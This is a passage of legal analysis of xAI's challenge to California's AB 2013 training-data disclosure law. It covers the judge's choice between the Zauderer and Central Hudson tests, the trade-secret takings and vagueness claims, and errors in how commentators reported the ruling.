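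This answer rebuts xAI's most striking quotation but not all of its evidence. xAI also quoted a milder statement from an earlier page of the same analysis, that documentation about training data would help "identify and mitigate biases", and presented this as the bill's purpose. The answer about the Labor Federation doesn't obviously cover this statement, and other judges may give it more weight.

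Even so, that statement is far from enough to show viewpoint discrimination. "Bias" in an AI system need not mean political bias. For example, a medical model trained mostly on data about men may give worse answers about women, and a hospital would want to know that for practical reasons. AB 2013 doesn't require developers to say whether their data is biased or to remove any of it, and it doesn't penalise them for using a particular source. xAI's more plausible fear is that developers will drop some datasets to avoid criticism once the public can see what they used. But many disclosure laws have a similar effect, including those that led food companies to change their recipes, and public criticism is different from a state order to change a model's views.

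### Why the judge preferred Central Hudson to Zauderer

Judge Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, so he had to choose between the two tests for it. He wrote that he might be inclined to find that AB 2013 met Zauderer's conditions. He applied Central Hudson instead because the Supreme Court has made only limited use of Zauderer outside misleading advertising, and he considered AB 2013 "even further afield" from the case that created the test.

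Judge Bernal cited *Milavetz* (2010), a Supreme Court case about advertisements by law firms that help people with debt. In that case, the Court noted that it had once applied Central Hudson to advertising that was not inherently misleading or likely to mislead. He reasoned that if Central Hudson governed such advertising, it was a better fit for a website summary that is not advertising.

*Milavetz* is an awkward authority for this because the Supreme Court applied *Zauderer* there and upheld the required disclosures. The earlier case it mentioned concerned limits on what lawyers could advertise, not requirements to disclose more.

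Nine years after *Milavetz*, the Ninth Circuit had also directly held, in *CTIA*, that *Zauderer* applies even when a state is not trying to prevent deception. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology point out that a larger panel of the court repeated this in 2019 in a case about health warnings for sugary drinks, and that several other federal appeals courts agree. They add that the Supreme Court referred to *Zauderer* in *Moody* when it discussed disclosure duties for social media companies that had nothing to do with misleading advertising.

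The Supreme Court also limited *Zauderer* in *NIFLA*, refusing to apply it to the pregnancy centres' notices because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". On copyright, AB 2013 requires developers to disclose only whether their data includes copyrighted material. *NIFLA*'s limit would matter if they had to say whether training on copyrighted books is fair. Similarly, the Ninth Circuit distinguished *NIFLA* in *CTIA* because, although people disagreed about the dangers of phone radiation, shops did not have to "take sides in a heated political controversy".

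A trial judge in California must follow the Ninth Circuit unless later authority has overtaken it, so Judge Bernal needed a stronger reason than *Milavetz* for not applying *Zauderer*. Perhaps he was being cautious, since judges disagree about how far *Zauderer* reaches. In *Stolfi* the Ninth Circuit avoided that issue by showing that Oregon's law survived the harder test, but this works only if the law clearly passes. Judge Bernal did not find that AB 2013 clearly passed *Central Hudson*, so his choice of test mattered. Given the findings he was inclined to make, xAI's claim would have looked much weaker under *Zauderer*.

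Judge Bernal also wrote that xAI "contends" that *Zauderer* provides the appropriate standard. That would be a strange request, because *Zauderer* is the easiest test for California to pass, and xAI's motion does not make it. In the free-speech part of the motion, on pages 18 to 21, xAI argued for strict scrutiny and then said that AB 2013 would fail "whatever form of heightened scrutiny applies". The motion's list of authorities includes neither *Zauderer* nor *Central Hudson*. As its fallback, xAI used a general version of intermediate scrutiny from *McCullen* (2014), a case about buffer zones outside abortion clinics. It cited *CTIA* only to show that irreparable harm is easy to establish in free-speech cases.

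xAI may have discussed Zauderer later, in its reply brief or at the hearing. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology write that on appeal xAI "dropped" its arguments that the disclosures are non-factual and controversial, which suggests that it had made them before Judge Bernal. But those are arguments against applying Zauderer. The likeliest explanations are that the judge wrote "Plaintiff" by mistake or that he compressed a more complicated argument, in which xAI said the law would fail even if Zauderer applied. PPC Land repeated the attribution, and its reversal of the two tests makes xAI's supposed position look sensible.

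### What California still has to prove

Judge Bernal applied Central Hudson and rejected xAI's argument that only its rivals could use information about datasets. He said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use such information to evaluate a model.

Judge Bernal was right not to assume that the law serves consumers in general. A business that buys an AI system for its legal department may have staff who understand what kinds of documents the developer used, but a few expert buyers don't prove that the law helps consumers as a whole. He noted that satisfying consumers' curiosity is usually not a substantial interest by itself, and left open whether later evidence would show that California wants more than transparency for its own sake.

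*Stolfi* gives California a good answer on this point. The trial judge had faulted Oregon for offering no data showing that price transparency makes drugs cheaper. The Ninth Circuit reversed because Oregon had never promised lower prices. Oregon's goal was to reduce the gap between what manufacturers know and what buyers know, and the majority thought it "common sense" that publishing information would do so. California can describe its own goal in the same way, since AI developers know far more about their products than their customers do.

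But Oregon had advantages that California lacks. Its legislature wrote the act's purposes into the text, including helping buyers negotiate discounts, while AB 2013 has no statement of purpose. Oregon also buys drugs itself, and its health authority spent more than $1.3 billion on them in 2022 for people in two public programmes. A large buyer could use a manufacturer's costs in a negotiation, but it is less obvious how a person choosing between Grok and ChatGPT would use a dataset's collection dates.

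California's position is even weaker on whether the law demands too much. PhRMA never argued that a more limited disclosure would be enough, so the majority in *Stolfi* had little to decide on this question. xAI does argue this, and says its published test results are the better guide for consumers. It also objects to documenting every model released since 2022, including those that few people still use. The objection about old models is probably its best argument, because a summary of an abandoned chatbot does little to help consumers choose a current one. The majority in *Stolfi* also counted it in Oregon's favour that the agency, rather than the manufacturers, published the information, and California can't claim that benefit.

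Central Hudson requires only a reasonable fit between the state's goal and what it makes companies do. California could argue that test results and training data provide different information. A test may show that a model gives good medical advice on average without revealing that the developer used patients' personal information to train it. Judge Bernal did not choose between these arguments. He wrote that it "simply remains to be seen" whether the state's interests went beyond transparency for its own sake.

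### One disclosure under the three tests

The number of data points is among the plainest facts on the list, and AB 2013 lets developers give it as a general range. For example, xAI might have written that it trained Grok on more than 10 trillion tokens, the figure it later gave for Grok 4.5 in Europe.

If strict scrutiny applied, California would almost certainly lose on this item. It would need a compelling interest, and helping people choose a chatbot is unlikely to qualify. Even if it did, the state could use less intrusive means. It could test the models and publish its own results, or collect the numbers and publish them itself, as the Supreme Court suggested in *Riley*.

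The question is much closer under Central Hudson. California has a substantial interest in letting consumers make informed choices, but it would have to show that the number helps them. A larger dataset may give a model wider knowledge, but "more than 10 trillion tokens" doesn't indicate the quality or subject of the data, and if every major developer gives a similar answer, the figure won't help anyone choose between them. California could call an expert to explain what users can learn from the figure, and xAI could call one to testify that they learn nothing. Allowing developers to give ranges makes the duty lighter, which helps California show that it does not demand too much, but it also makes the answer less informative, which makes it harder to show that consumers benefit.

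California should win easily under Zauderer. The number is either true or false, and stating it doesn't commit xAI to a position on any public controversy. Disclosing it is reasonably related to helping people understand a product. The relevant burden is mainly the risk of discouraging other speech, and xAI would remain free to add that quality matters more than quantity. The state would not have to prove that the figure changes anyone's decision.

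xAI's objection that the size of its datasets is secret would probably not change these results. PhRMA made a similar complaint about internal decisions on prices, and the majority in *Stolfi* replied that it had cited no authority for giving confidentiality a role in the First Amendment analysis. Secrecy matters mainly to xAI's separate property claim. And if a court did find that this one item went too far, it would not necessarily block the other eleven. The majority in *Stolfi* noted that courts normally strike down only the invalid part of a state law.

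### A "distinct possibility" of winning

Judge Bernal wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits under Central Hudson", which was not enough for an injunction. He did not say how close xAI had come, and his wording does not imply nearly even odds.

The concession concerns one particular test. Judge Bernal did not find a distinct possibility that AB 2013 would fail Zauderer, so if the Ninth Circuit applied that test instead, his assessment of xAI's chances would no longer apply. If the court decided that the summaries were not commercial speech, xAI's chances would be much better than he thought.

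There is also some tension in how he handled the lack of evidence. He wrote that under Central Hudson the state "must establish" that its law meets the test, which might suggest that a gap in the evidence should count against California. He found the information before him insufficient and ruled against xAI, because xAI had its own burden as the party seeking the injunction. When neither side has produced much evidence, the two burdens lead to opposite results, and he did not explain in any detail why xAI's should prevail.

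At a trial, xAI could offer surveys or experiments on whether people understand the summaries and use them to choose a model. California could show how journalists, researchers and business customers have used them. If the state accepted the general summaries that developers published in early 2026 as sufficient, it would have the harder task of showing that consumers benefit from documents as vague as OpenAI's.

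## The March ruling on trade secrets, vagueness and the right to sue

Judge Bernal first ruled that xAI had the right to sue (standing), which California had disputed. He then rejected the company's property and vagueness claims, mainly because it had told him too little about its own datasets and systems.

### Why xAI could sue before California enforced the law

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff has to show an injury, or a real threat of one, that the defendant's conduct causes and a court order would relieve. California had taken no action against xAI under AB 2013. According to PPC Land, Judge Bernal still found a credible threat of enforcement, because xAI had complied only in part, evidently did not want to disclose more, and had no assurance that the state would not enforce the law against it.

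*Stolfi*, the 2025 decision on Oregon's drug-price law, supports him. Oregon lets manufacturers mark information as a trade secret, and the state agency may then publish it only if the public interest requires disclosure. By PhRMA's count, manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by December 2023. The agency had published none of them. The Ninth Circuit still allowed the suit because Oregon had not disavowed using its power to publish. The state's lawyer had conceded that the lawsuit might have been one reason the agency held back.

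Bonta might have ended xAI's case by announcing that its short disclosure was enough, but other developers would then have expected the same treatment. He left open the possibility of enforcing the law against xAI, which gave the company standing to sue.

### How a trade secret can be property

The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. Monsanto made pesticides and had to give the Environmental Protection Agency data about them before it could sell them. It objected to the agency disclosing that data. The Court's answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted it:

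- Before 1972 the law did not say whether the agency could disclose the data, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy.
- From 1972 to 1978 the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and barred the agency from publishing it. Disclosing that data could be a taking.
- After 1978 the law allowed the agency to publish health, safety and environmental data. Monsanto knew this when it submitted the data, so disclosure was not a taking.

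xAI cannot point to a promise like the one Monsanto had between 1972 and 1978. It relies on California and federal trade-secret statutes, but in *Monsanto* the Court refused to treat a federal trade-secrets law as a guarantee of confidentiality. On the other hand, Monsanto had handed its data to a regulator in exchange for permission to sell pesticides. xAI developed its datasets in private and did not need a licence to release Grok.

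### The two takings theories

xAI's more ambitious theory was that AB 2013 is an outright, or "per se", taking. It relied on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by giving union organisers access to farms. The Court treated an owner's right to keep others out as a fundamental part of owning property. In its motion, xAI argued that this right is even more central to a trade secret, which is worth nothing to its owner as a secret once everyone knows it. If a court agreed, it would not weigh the law's benefits against xAI's loss. California would simply have to pay.

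Hattingh, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, knew of no case where this argument about trade secrets had succeeded. He also pointed out that AB 2013 would destroy the property rather than transfer it to someone else, so the usual analysis does not fit well. xAI responds that its rivals would in effect receive the property.

The Ninth Circuit had already declined to find a per se taking in *Stolfi*, although PhRMA's argument was slightly different. PhRMA relied on *Lucas* (1992), a case about a rule that left land without any economic use, and did not claim that Oregon had physically taken anything. xAI can therefore say that the judges did not decide its *Cedar Point* argument. This probably doesn't help it much below the Supreme Court, because the judges noted that *Monsanto* had treated the disclosure of trade secrets as a possible regulatory taking, and they quoted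 an earlier Ninth Circuit decision that "no one conceives of" disclosure requirements as physical takings.

xAI's second theory was that AB 2013 is a regulatory taking, a rule that restricts the use of property so severely that the state must compensate the owner. Courts decide this under *Penn Central* (1978), a case about New York's Grand Central station. They consider how much the rule costs the owner, whether it upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably invested, and what kind of government action it is. xAI argued that it had invested in the expectation of secrecy, that disclosure would destroy its competitive edge, and that the law would mostly benefit its competitors.

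Even if xAI proved a taking, it might not get an injunction, because the Fifth Amendment allows the government to take property for public use if it pays compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court refused to block the disclosures because the company could sue for compensation afterwards. xAI argues that California provides no way to compensate it, but if that is wrong, the usual remedy would be money.

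### Why the judge did not reach either theory

Judge Bernal found that xAI had not shown it was likely to have a trade secret that AB 2013 would expose, so he did not have to choose between *Cedar Point* and *Penn Central*. He accepted that datasets and details about them could hypothetically be trade secrets. But the Ninth Circuit requires companies to identify their secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field, and xAI had mostly described the AI industry.

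According to PPC Land's account of the order, xAI's complaint conceded that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use" and argued that the differences were valuable. It did not allege that xAI's own datasets were unique, that they were much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law quotes the judge criticizing xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

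The motion had much the same weakness, although xAI supported it with two sworn declarations. xAI described its security in detail: confidentiality agreements, access limited by role and time, security alerts and simulated breaches. This is good evidence that the company tries to keep its datasets secret, but xAI was much vaguer about what the secrets were. One important sentence begins with a condition, "So long as xAI uses datasets that its competitors do not".

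In its motion, xAI named the legal website Justia and the Government Publishing Office as less obvious sources of legal data that some developers might use. With this example, xAI explained how a developer could have a secret but left out any claim that it had one itself.

To make a specific claim, xAI might allege that it trained Grok on 200,000 briefs from a particular private archive, that no competitor has them, and that they improve Grok's answers to legal questions. xAI would also have to explain that a competitor who learned the archive's name could license the same briefs, and that AB 2013 would force xAI to publish the name. It could ask to file the details under seal, so that the judge and the state's lawyers could read them but competitors could not.

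The last step would be the hardest, because if "licensed legal documents" is a sufficient description of the source, the archive's name stays secret and California has taken nothing. xAI accepted a similar limit for some other topics, such as copyright and personal information, where it claimed a taking only if the state wanted more than a yes-or-no answer.

xAI could also claim its mixture of data as a secret, since courts have protected new combinations of public information. But none of the twelve topics expressly asks for the proportions. If developers had to give a size for each dataset separately, competitors could work out something about the mixture, though general ranges would hide most of it. Hattingh argues that for a per se taking it would not be enough for a summary to provide clues to a secret, or even to reveal part of it.

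The judge's demand for specifics was reasonable, even though federal law does not always require them so early. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Went Too Far Striking Trade Secrets Claims, 9th Cir. Says* describes *Quintara* (2025), where a judge effectively dismissed a biotech company's claims about nine of eleven alleged secrets. The Ninth Circuit reversed him. The federal statute, unlike California's, does not require a company to identify its secrets with "reasonable particularity" before discovery, the stage when the parties exchange evidence. xAI cited *Quintara* in its motion, but only for the point that trade secrets get their value from nondisclosure. The decision would not have helped xAI much, because xAI already knows what is in its own datasets, while a company that suspects theft may need discovery to find out what was taken. xAI also asked for an injunction before discovery, so it needed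 evidence at that point.

The order does not prevent xAI from bringing its takings claim again. *Trade Secrets 2026*, a legal guide by Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), emphasises that the judge rejected the claim "as pled". *When Courts Become the Regulator*, by Jones Walker partner Loring (2026), likewise calls the trade-secret argument the weakest on the record but still open. Loring counts trade secrets and takings as two of xAI's three constitutional arguments and leaves out vagueness. Trade secrets and takings are one claim, in which the trade secret is the property and its forced disclosure is the taking, so the failure to identify a secret defeated the whole claim.

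### What *Stolfi* would mean for a better-supported claim

If xAI identified a secret, California would next argue that *Stolfi* defeats a regulatory takings claim. In that case, the Ninth Circuit found that none of the *Penn Central* factors supported PhRMA. California's law differs from the law in *Stolfi* on each factor.

| Factor | Oregon's drug-price law | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | Manufacturers work in a heavily regulated industry, and Oregon has had a public-interest exception in its trade-secrets act since 1987 | xAI began developing models in 2023, when there was little regulation of AI |
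| Economic impact | It varies, because the agency might publish only part of a secret | It depends on how much detail a "high-level summary" needs |
| Type of government action | The agency publishes a trade secret only if it finds that the public interest requires it | Developers must publish in every case, with no exemption for trade secrets |

PhRMA had also made its task harder by arguing that every use of Oregon's exception would be a taking. The judges could reject that argument by imagining one use that would not be a taking. xAI needs to prove only that California would take xAI's own secrets.

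The disagreement over expectations is the most important. The judges in *Stolfi* reasoned that drug companies should expect disclosure rules and can stop selling in Oregon if they value their secrets more than those sales. Judge Bea, who dissented on free speech, agreed that the takings claim failed, but his reason was the exception already in Oregon's trade-secret laws. California would need to find a comparable exception in its own law to use his narrower reasoning.

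According to xAI's Supreme Court brief supporting PhRMA, California argued that xAI should have expected more regulatory scrutiny even though generative AI is new. Hattingh largely agrees. He notes that California already requires disclosures about the chemicals in cleaning products, cookware and menstrual products, and he thinks a developer in such a new field could not reasonably assume regulation would never come.

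But a company can expect some regulation without expecting to have to publish the sources of its training data. xAI can also cite *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which the federal appeals court in Boston sided with tobacco companies that wanted to keep their ingredients secret, even though the industry was heavily regulated. That decision doesn't bind courts in California, but it is awkward for supporters of AB 2013 who compare its summaries to ingredient labels. California's argument is fairly strong if the state requires only general summaries, and much weaker if it requires the names of private sources.

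The Supreme Court could still change this part of the law. In its petition against *Stolfi*, PhRMA (2026) asks whether companies in "highly regulated" industries "categorically" lack reasonable expectations in their trade secrets. That overstates the decision, since the *Stolfi* judges said that expectations would vary with the secret and the public interest involved. The Supreme Court was interested enough to ask for the federal government's views on 22 June, as Moreno (2026) reported in *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*. In *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*, Scherer (2026) sees broader implications for state laws that compel companies to disclose trade secrets. A win for PhRMA would help xAI argue that it had reasonable expectations in its trade secrets, but xAI would still have to identify those secrets.

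### The law's reach back to 2022

Hattingh, Sokhansanj and Loring all think it could help xAI that AB 2013 applies retroactively to systems released since January 2022. Sokhansanj explains that a takings claim depends on what a company could reasonably expect when it developed the information, and a developer could not have planned for a law that did not yet exist.

Hattingh adds that the law's coverage of models already released weakens one of California's best defences. The state can argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in California and that developers are free to stay away. This argument works for unreleased models but is weak for Grok-1, which xAI released before the bill existed, because the company cannot undo its decision to enter the market.

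This argument is strongest for Grok-1 and fairly strong for Grok-2, which came out while the bill was before the legislature. It is weaker for Grok-3 and Grok-4, because xAI released them after the governor had signed the law and so knew its terms. California could compare those releases to the data that Monsanto submitted after 1978.

The secrets that xAI developed without any warning are also its oldest, and competitors may no longer care how it trained a chatbot in 2023. xAI would have a stronger argument if it could show that it still uses some of the same sources or cleaning methods, because a summary of Grok-1's training data could then reveal something valuable about its current models. But California could answer that xAI chose to keep using those sources in new products after the law had passed.

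Judge Bernal did not need to decide any of this in March. If xAI identifies a secret from before 2024 that is still valuable, the law's reach back to 2022 will probably be its best argument on expectations. A court could accept that argument without striking down the duty for new models.

### Whether the law is too vague

A law violates due process if it doesn't give an ordinary person fair notice of what it requires, or if it is so open-ended that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts are stricter when a law affects speech.

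xAI's first complaint was that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point". A dataset could be each collection that a developer downloads from a website, or the public internet as a whole. Judge Bernal replied that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint and had not alleged that it was ambiguous by industry standards. The extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy show that he made the point about ease only for "dataset".

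His answer is less convincing for "data point". A developer could count tokens, documents or images, and get totals that differ by a factor of a thousand or more. But the law allows general ranges, and a developer can state which unit it used. The ambiguity seems more like careless drafting than a constitutional defect.

xAI also objected that the list of twelve topics is open-ended. Judge Bernal conceded that "high-level summary" is "not the picture of clarity standing alone", but he thought that the list made it clear enough. The Ninth Circuit has held that criteria are not vague merely because a law fails to set out a list of factors. He reasoned that an incomplete list must be at least as clear as no list.

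That is partly sensible, but a list of things to publish differs from a list of factors for making a decision, because a developer needs to know when it has published enough. The attorney general could have helped by issuing guidance, but had not done so when Sokhansanj wrote in January.

Judge Bernal was least certain about whether the summary must cover only "training" data or everything used in "development". xAI says developers use far fewer datasets for training than for development as a whole. The judge wrote that he would need more evidence about what the legislature intended and how the industry uses the terms. xAI could fairly ask how it was supposed to understand a requirement that a federal judge could not yet interpret. The usual answer is that courts routinely resolve ambiguities in statutes, and an unclear provision is not necessarily unconstitutional.

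Finally, xAI asked whether developers must document models that they license from others, or incorporate into their own products and optimise. Judge Bernal refused to decide this because xAI had not alleged that it had any such systems.

### As-applied or facial

Judge Bernal's answer on licensed models depended on what kind of challenge he thought xAI had brought. He wrote that the company had "been clear" that its challenge was as-applied, meaning that it claimed the law is unconstitutional for xAI, whereas a facial challenge attacks the law as such. But xAI's motion describes the vagueness claim as both, in the opening notice and again in the argument. Unless xAI narrowed the claim later, in its reply or at the hearing, the judge misdescribed it.

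In an as-applied challenge, xAI has to rely on problems it faces itself, so a question about licensed models matters only if xAI has some. A successful facial challenge could stop California from enforcing the law against anyone, while an as-applied victory would protect only xAI.

Treating the claim as facial would probably not have changed the result. Courts deliberately make facial challenges hard to win. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit said that PhRMA had to show either that the law had no valid applications or that the law lacked a "plainly legitimate sweep". AB 2013 has some clear applications, such as requiring developers to disclose whether they bought or licensed their datasets. An as-applied challenge was therefore the better choice for xAI, but it required facts about the company that xAI had not supplied.

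### What evidence xAI would need next time

For the takings claim, xAI should start with a few secrets instead of claiming nearly everything about its datasets. In a sealed statement, an engineer could name a source or describe a cleaning method, say when xAI developed it, and explain why competitors don't know about it. An expert could compare a model trained with the data to one trained without it. Dataset size would be a poor choice of secret now that xAI has published minimum figures in Europe.

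xAI would then have to connect each secret to one of the twelve topics and show that California requires enough detail to reveal it. It could draft the summary that it believes the law demands and ask the state, during discovery, whether a shorter one would do. If California accepted the shorter version, xAI would lose most of its takings claim but would at last know what it has to publish. If the state insisted on more, xAI would have the evidence that it lacked in March.

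The vagueness claim needs evidence about how people in the industry use the law's terms. xAI could ask experienced engineers from several companies to count the data points in the same dataset, or to list the datasets used in a model's "development". Widely different answers would support its claim that the law gives no fair notice. xAI should also say whether it offers Californians any models licensed from someone else.

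## How commentators read the free-speech ruling

Lawyers and journalists began publishing accounts of the ruling on the day it came out. They mostly reported the result correctly, but several were wrong about how far Judge Bernal had endorsed AB 2013 or which test he had applied. Those mistakes matter most to people who want to write a similar law or challenge one.

### How far the judge endorsed the law

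The Volokh Conspiracy, a group blog written mostly by law professors, published long extracts from the order on 10 March under the headline "California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment". Between two of the extracts, the blog adds that the court held the law "likely constitutional" as a regulation of commercial speech. Judge Bernal was more cautious in the extracts, writing that xAI had not shown it was likely to win and that he had too little information to conclude that it would.

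Judge Bernal ruled against xAI because the evidence was thin and xAI had the burden of proof. He did not estimate xAI's odds of winning in the end, so the ruling does not imply that California's law is likely to survive.

The blog's wording is more accurate for some parts of the order than for others. Judge Bernal was fairly firm that the summaries are commercial speech, although he later restated even this as xAI's failure to show the opposite. The blog also says he held that the law was "likely not unconstitutionally vague". He said something close to that about the open-ended list of topics, but he left the overall vagueness claim open to later evidence.

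The full post includes the "distinct possibility" passage and gives an accurate picture, but the headline alone could mislead readers. A legislator in another state might copy AB 2013, believing that a federal judge had approved it, and collect no evidence that people use such summaries. A company might decide that challenging the copied law was hopeless, even though the judge had described the kind of evidence that could defeat it.

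The headline of Fisher Phillips' *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI's Trade Secret Defense* (2026) overstates the ruling. The judge did not uphold the law, and xAI is the plaintiff, so its trade-secret argument is not a defence. In the text, the firm says more accurately that xAI had not shown a violation of the First Amendment "at this stage". The firm's clients are employers, and the error matters little to them because the law is in force either way. It would matter more to a developer deciding whether to join a long legal fight.

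The history of other California disclosure laws is a good reason not to read too much into a refused injunction. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge William Shubb refused to block the law on social media companies' reports, and the Ninth Circuit reversed him on 4 September 2024. The Volokh Conspiracy had covered Shubb's ruling in *Requiring Web Sites to Post and Report Terms of Service*, a headline that continued "Doesn't Violate First Amendment", without the qualifier "likely".

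The two climate laws had a similar history. Morrison Foerster recounts that a trial court in the Central District refused to block either of them in August 2025. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit found that one of them, which would require companies to report their climate-related financial risks, probably violated the First Amendment, as did part of the other. Two cases are too few to predict the result for AB 2013, but they show that an appeals court can still rule against a law after a trial judge refuses to block it.

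The news services were more careful. Bloomberg Law wrote that the law stands "for now". MLex quoted the "distinct possibility" line in its summary on the evening of the ruling, but left out the next words, "under Central Hudson", which limit the statement to one test.

### Eugene Volokh's own case

Eugene Volokh, the law professor who founded the blog, has himself sued over a disclosure law. In *Volokh v. James* he challenged a New York law that requires social networks to publish a policy on how they respond to hateful posts. The trial court applied strict scrutiny, as law professor Eric Goldman noted when he discussed *X Corp.* in Eric Goldman's blog post *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, issued an opinion in 2025. Law360 also lists a brief by Volokh and the Protect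 The First Foundation among the filings in *X Corp.*

The blog post describes what the court did and doesn't argue whether the judge was right, so its headline isn't a concession by an opponent of compelled speech. Opposing New York's law while accepting California's would also be consistent, because a policy on hateful posts requires a website to take a position on a contested subject, unlike a count of data points. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology even cite the 2025 opinion in support of California, in the part of their brief that answers xAI's arguments against treating the summaries as commercial speech.

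### Two errors about Zauderer

Loring, the Jones Walker partner, is right that Judge Bernal did not endorse the law, but he misidentifies the test the judge used. He writes that Bernal "applied the Zauderer framework", but Bernal said only that he might be inclined to find Zauderer's conditions met, and then chose Central Hudson. Loring never mentions Central Hudson. He calls Zauderer deferential and then says that "under that analysis" the disclosures face intermediate scrutiny, which merges the two tests.

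Sokhansanj's description fits the dispute as it stood in January, before the ruling. He explained the case in terms of Zauderer because xAI was attacking that test. The company wanted courts to confine it to disclosures that prevent deception in advertising, or to speech that proposes a commercial transaction. Loring describes the same two limits. Both also mention that the Supreme Court had recently declined to reconsider the test in a dispute over graphic warnings on cigarettes. That refusal has little bearing on AB 2013, because the Court sets no precedent when it declines to hear a case.

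A legislator who relied on Loring and copied AB 2013, including its coverage of every system released since 2022, would prepare to defend the law under the easier test. She might have no answer when a company asked why anyone needs a summary for an abandoned chatbot. A company that relied on Loring might not commission a survey on whether consumers understand the summaries, although the judge had said that evidence of their "limited utility" could matter.

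PPC Land correctly reports that the judge applied the Central Hudson test, but it gets the comparison backwards when it adds "rather than the stricter Zauderer test xAI had urged". Zauderer is the more lenient test, and according to Sokhansanj, xAI had argued from the start that it should not cover AB 2013 at all. The judge's puzzling statement that xAI favoured Zauderer probably caused the confusion.

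This error could do more damage than Loring's if a lawyer acted on it. A company might ask a court to apply Zauderer, the test under which it would be most likely to lose. A legislator might make her law much harder to defend by trying to avoid Zauderer, for example by asking developers for opinions as well as facts. Anyone who relied on PPC Land's ranking to follow the appeal would also be puzzled that California's supporters were asking for Zauderer.

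PPC Land's broader conclusion is sounder. It treats the commercial-speech finding as an early sign that disclosure laws will be hard to overturn, because the state avoids strict scrutiny. Avoiding strict scrutiny does help the state, but "hard to overturn" is optimistic for a law that the judge thought xAI had a distinct possibility of defeating.

### A win under a harder test

Sokhansanj and Arnold, researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, offer the best reading of the order. In June, they wrote that California won, but under "a more searching review" than courts have traditionally applied to disclosure laws. Their reading explains both the result and the judge's hesitation.

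Commentators write that, until fairly recently, courts usually treated factual disclosures by businesses as commercial speech and reviewed them under Zauderer. Courts have applied that standard to warnings about cigarettes and sugar, country-of-origin labels on meat, and a federal rule that required companies to explain why they were buying back their own shares. The share rule is a useful comparison for AB 2013, which also requires developers to give some reasons, such as why they cleaned their data.

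Sokhansanj and Arnold find that judges now disagree about how Zauderer and Central Hudson fit together. On the broadest view, Zauderer governs laws that require commercial speech and Central Hudson governs laws that restrict it. Other courts treat Zauderer as an exception and apply Central Hudson if a disclosure does not qualify. Some courts start with Central Hudson and, if the law passes, do not decide whether Zauderer applies. A minority of judges, along with companies that challenge disclosure laws, would apply Zauderer only to disclosures meant to prevent deception.

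Judge Bernal did not adopt the minority view outright, but his reason for not applying Zauderer is also the main argument for that view. His reasoning on this point helps companies, even though xAI lost. Readers would not learn this from The Volokh Conspiracy's headline or Loring's article.

The review in xAI v. Bonta was stricter than the Ninth Circuit's review of the phone-radiation warning in 2019 and about as strict as its review of Oregon's drug-price law in 2025. It was more lenient than the Ninth Circuit's review of two California laws in 2024, when that court applied strict scrutiny. The November climate ruling, which left the Zauderer question open, fits Sokhansanj and Arnold's account well.

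Their account needs two small corrections. They write that the judge found it too early to decide whether the law demands more than necessary, but he also left open whether California's interest goes beyond transparency for its own sake, so the state may have more to prove than they suggest. Like MLex, they also omit "under Central Hudson" when they quote the "distinct possibility" line, and apply the line to xAI's First Amendment challenge in general.

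Sokhansanj and Arnold also suggest that judges may be warier of disclosures that make a product sound harmful, or that undercut a company's own message, than of disclosures that simply explain how the product works. They describe this as an unstated distinction, not a formal rule. It fits the cancer warnings for glyphosate, which failed, but not the phone-radiation warning, which survived. Most of AB 2013's requirements would be on the safer side. The questions about copyrighted material and personal information are less comfortable for developers, but even there developers would be disclosing facts for the public to judge.

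The newsletter Popular AI gave a better short summary of the ruling than the law firms did. Its November article correctly describes the ruling in one sentence, including the legal test and the early state of the evidence.

### Whether the judge was too kind to California

Critics of the earlier California law at issue in *X Corp.* have made an argument that could also apply to this ruling. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, collected some of their objections. Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, thought California was using transparency as "a weapon" to make social media companies moderate content it disliked. Goldman warned in 2022 that by singling out certain categories of content, legislators were telling platforms which editorial decisions would please regulators.

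A critic could similarly argue that AB 2013's twelve topics are not neutral. California asks about copyrighted material and personal information because people object to developers using them. On this view, Judge Bernal should have paid more attention to the indirect pressure on developers to stop using such data.

Still, the comparison with *X Corp.* is limited because AB 2013 does not ask developers for political judgments. A developer that licenses books instead of copying them changes how it gets its data without being told what its model should say about politics.

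AEI also notes Justice Clarence Thomas's call for the Supreme Court to reconsider Zauderer. If the Court did so, many disclosure laws would be at risk. But Judge Bernal was cautious and did not rely on that test, so his order would lose little support, which could help California.

California's supporters have the opposite complaint, that the judge applied too strict a test. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, want the Ninth Circuit to apply Zauderer, and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) announces a brief that also favours a more relaxed standard. They have the better argument on the precedents. But PPC Land, which is not a reliable guide to these tests, reports that California itself asked Judge Bernal to apply Central Hudson. If so, the state got the test it requested and is in a weaker position to complain.

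The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also argues that transparency laws help people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens". That is a good reason to want such laws, but the reference to citizens could weaken California's case. The state needs the summaries to count as commercial speech, and when its supporters present them as a contribution to public debate, they make them sound more like fully protected speech.

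### Warnings about other transparency laws

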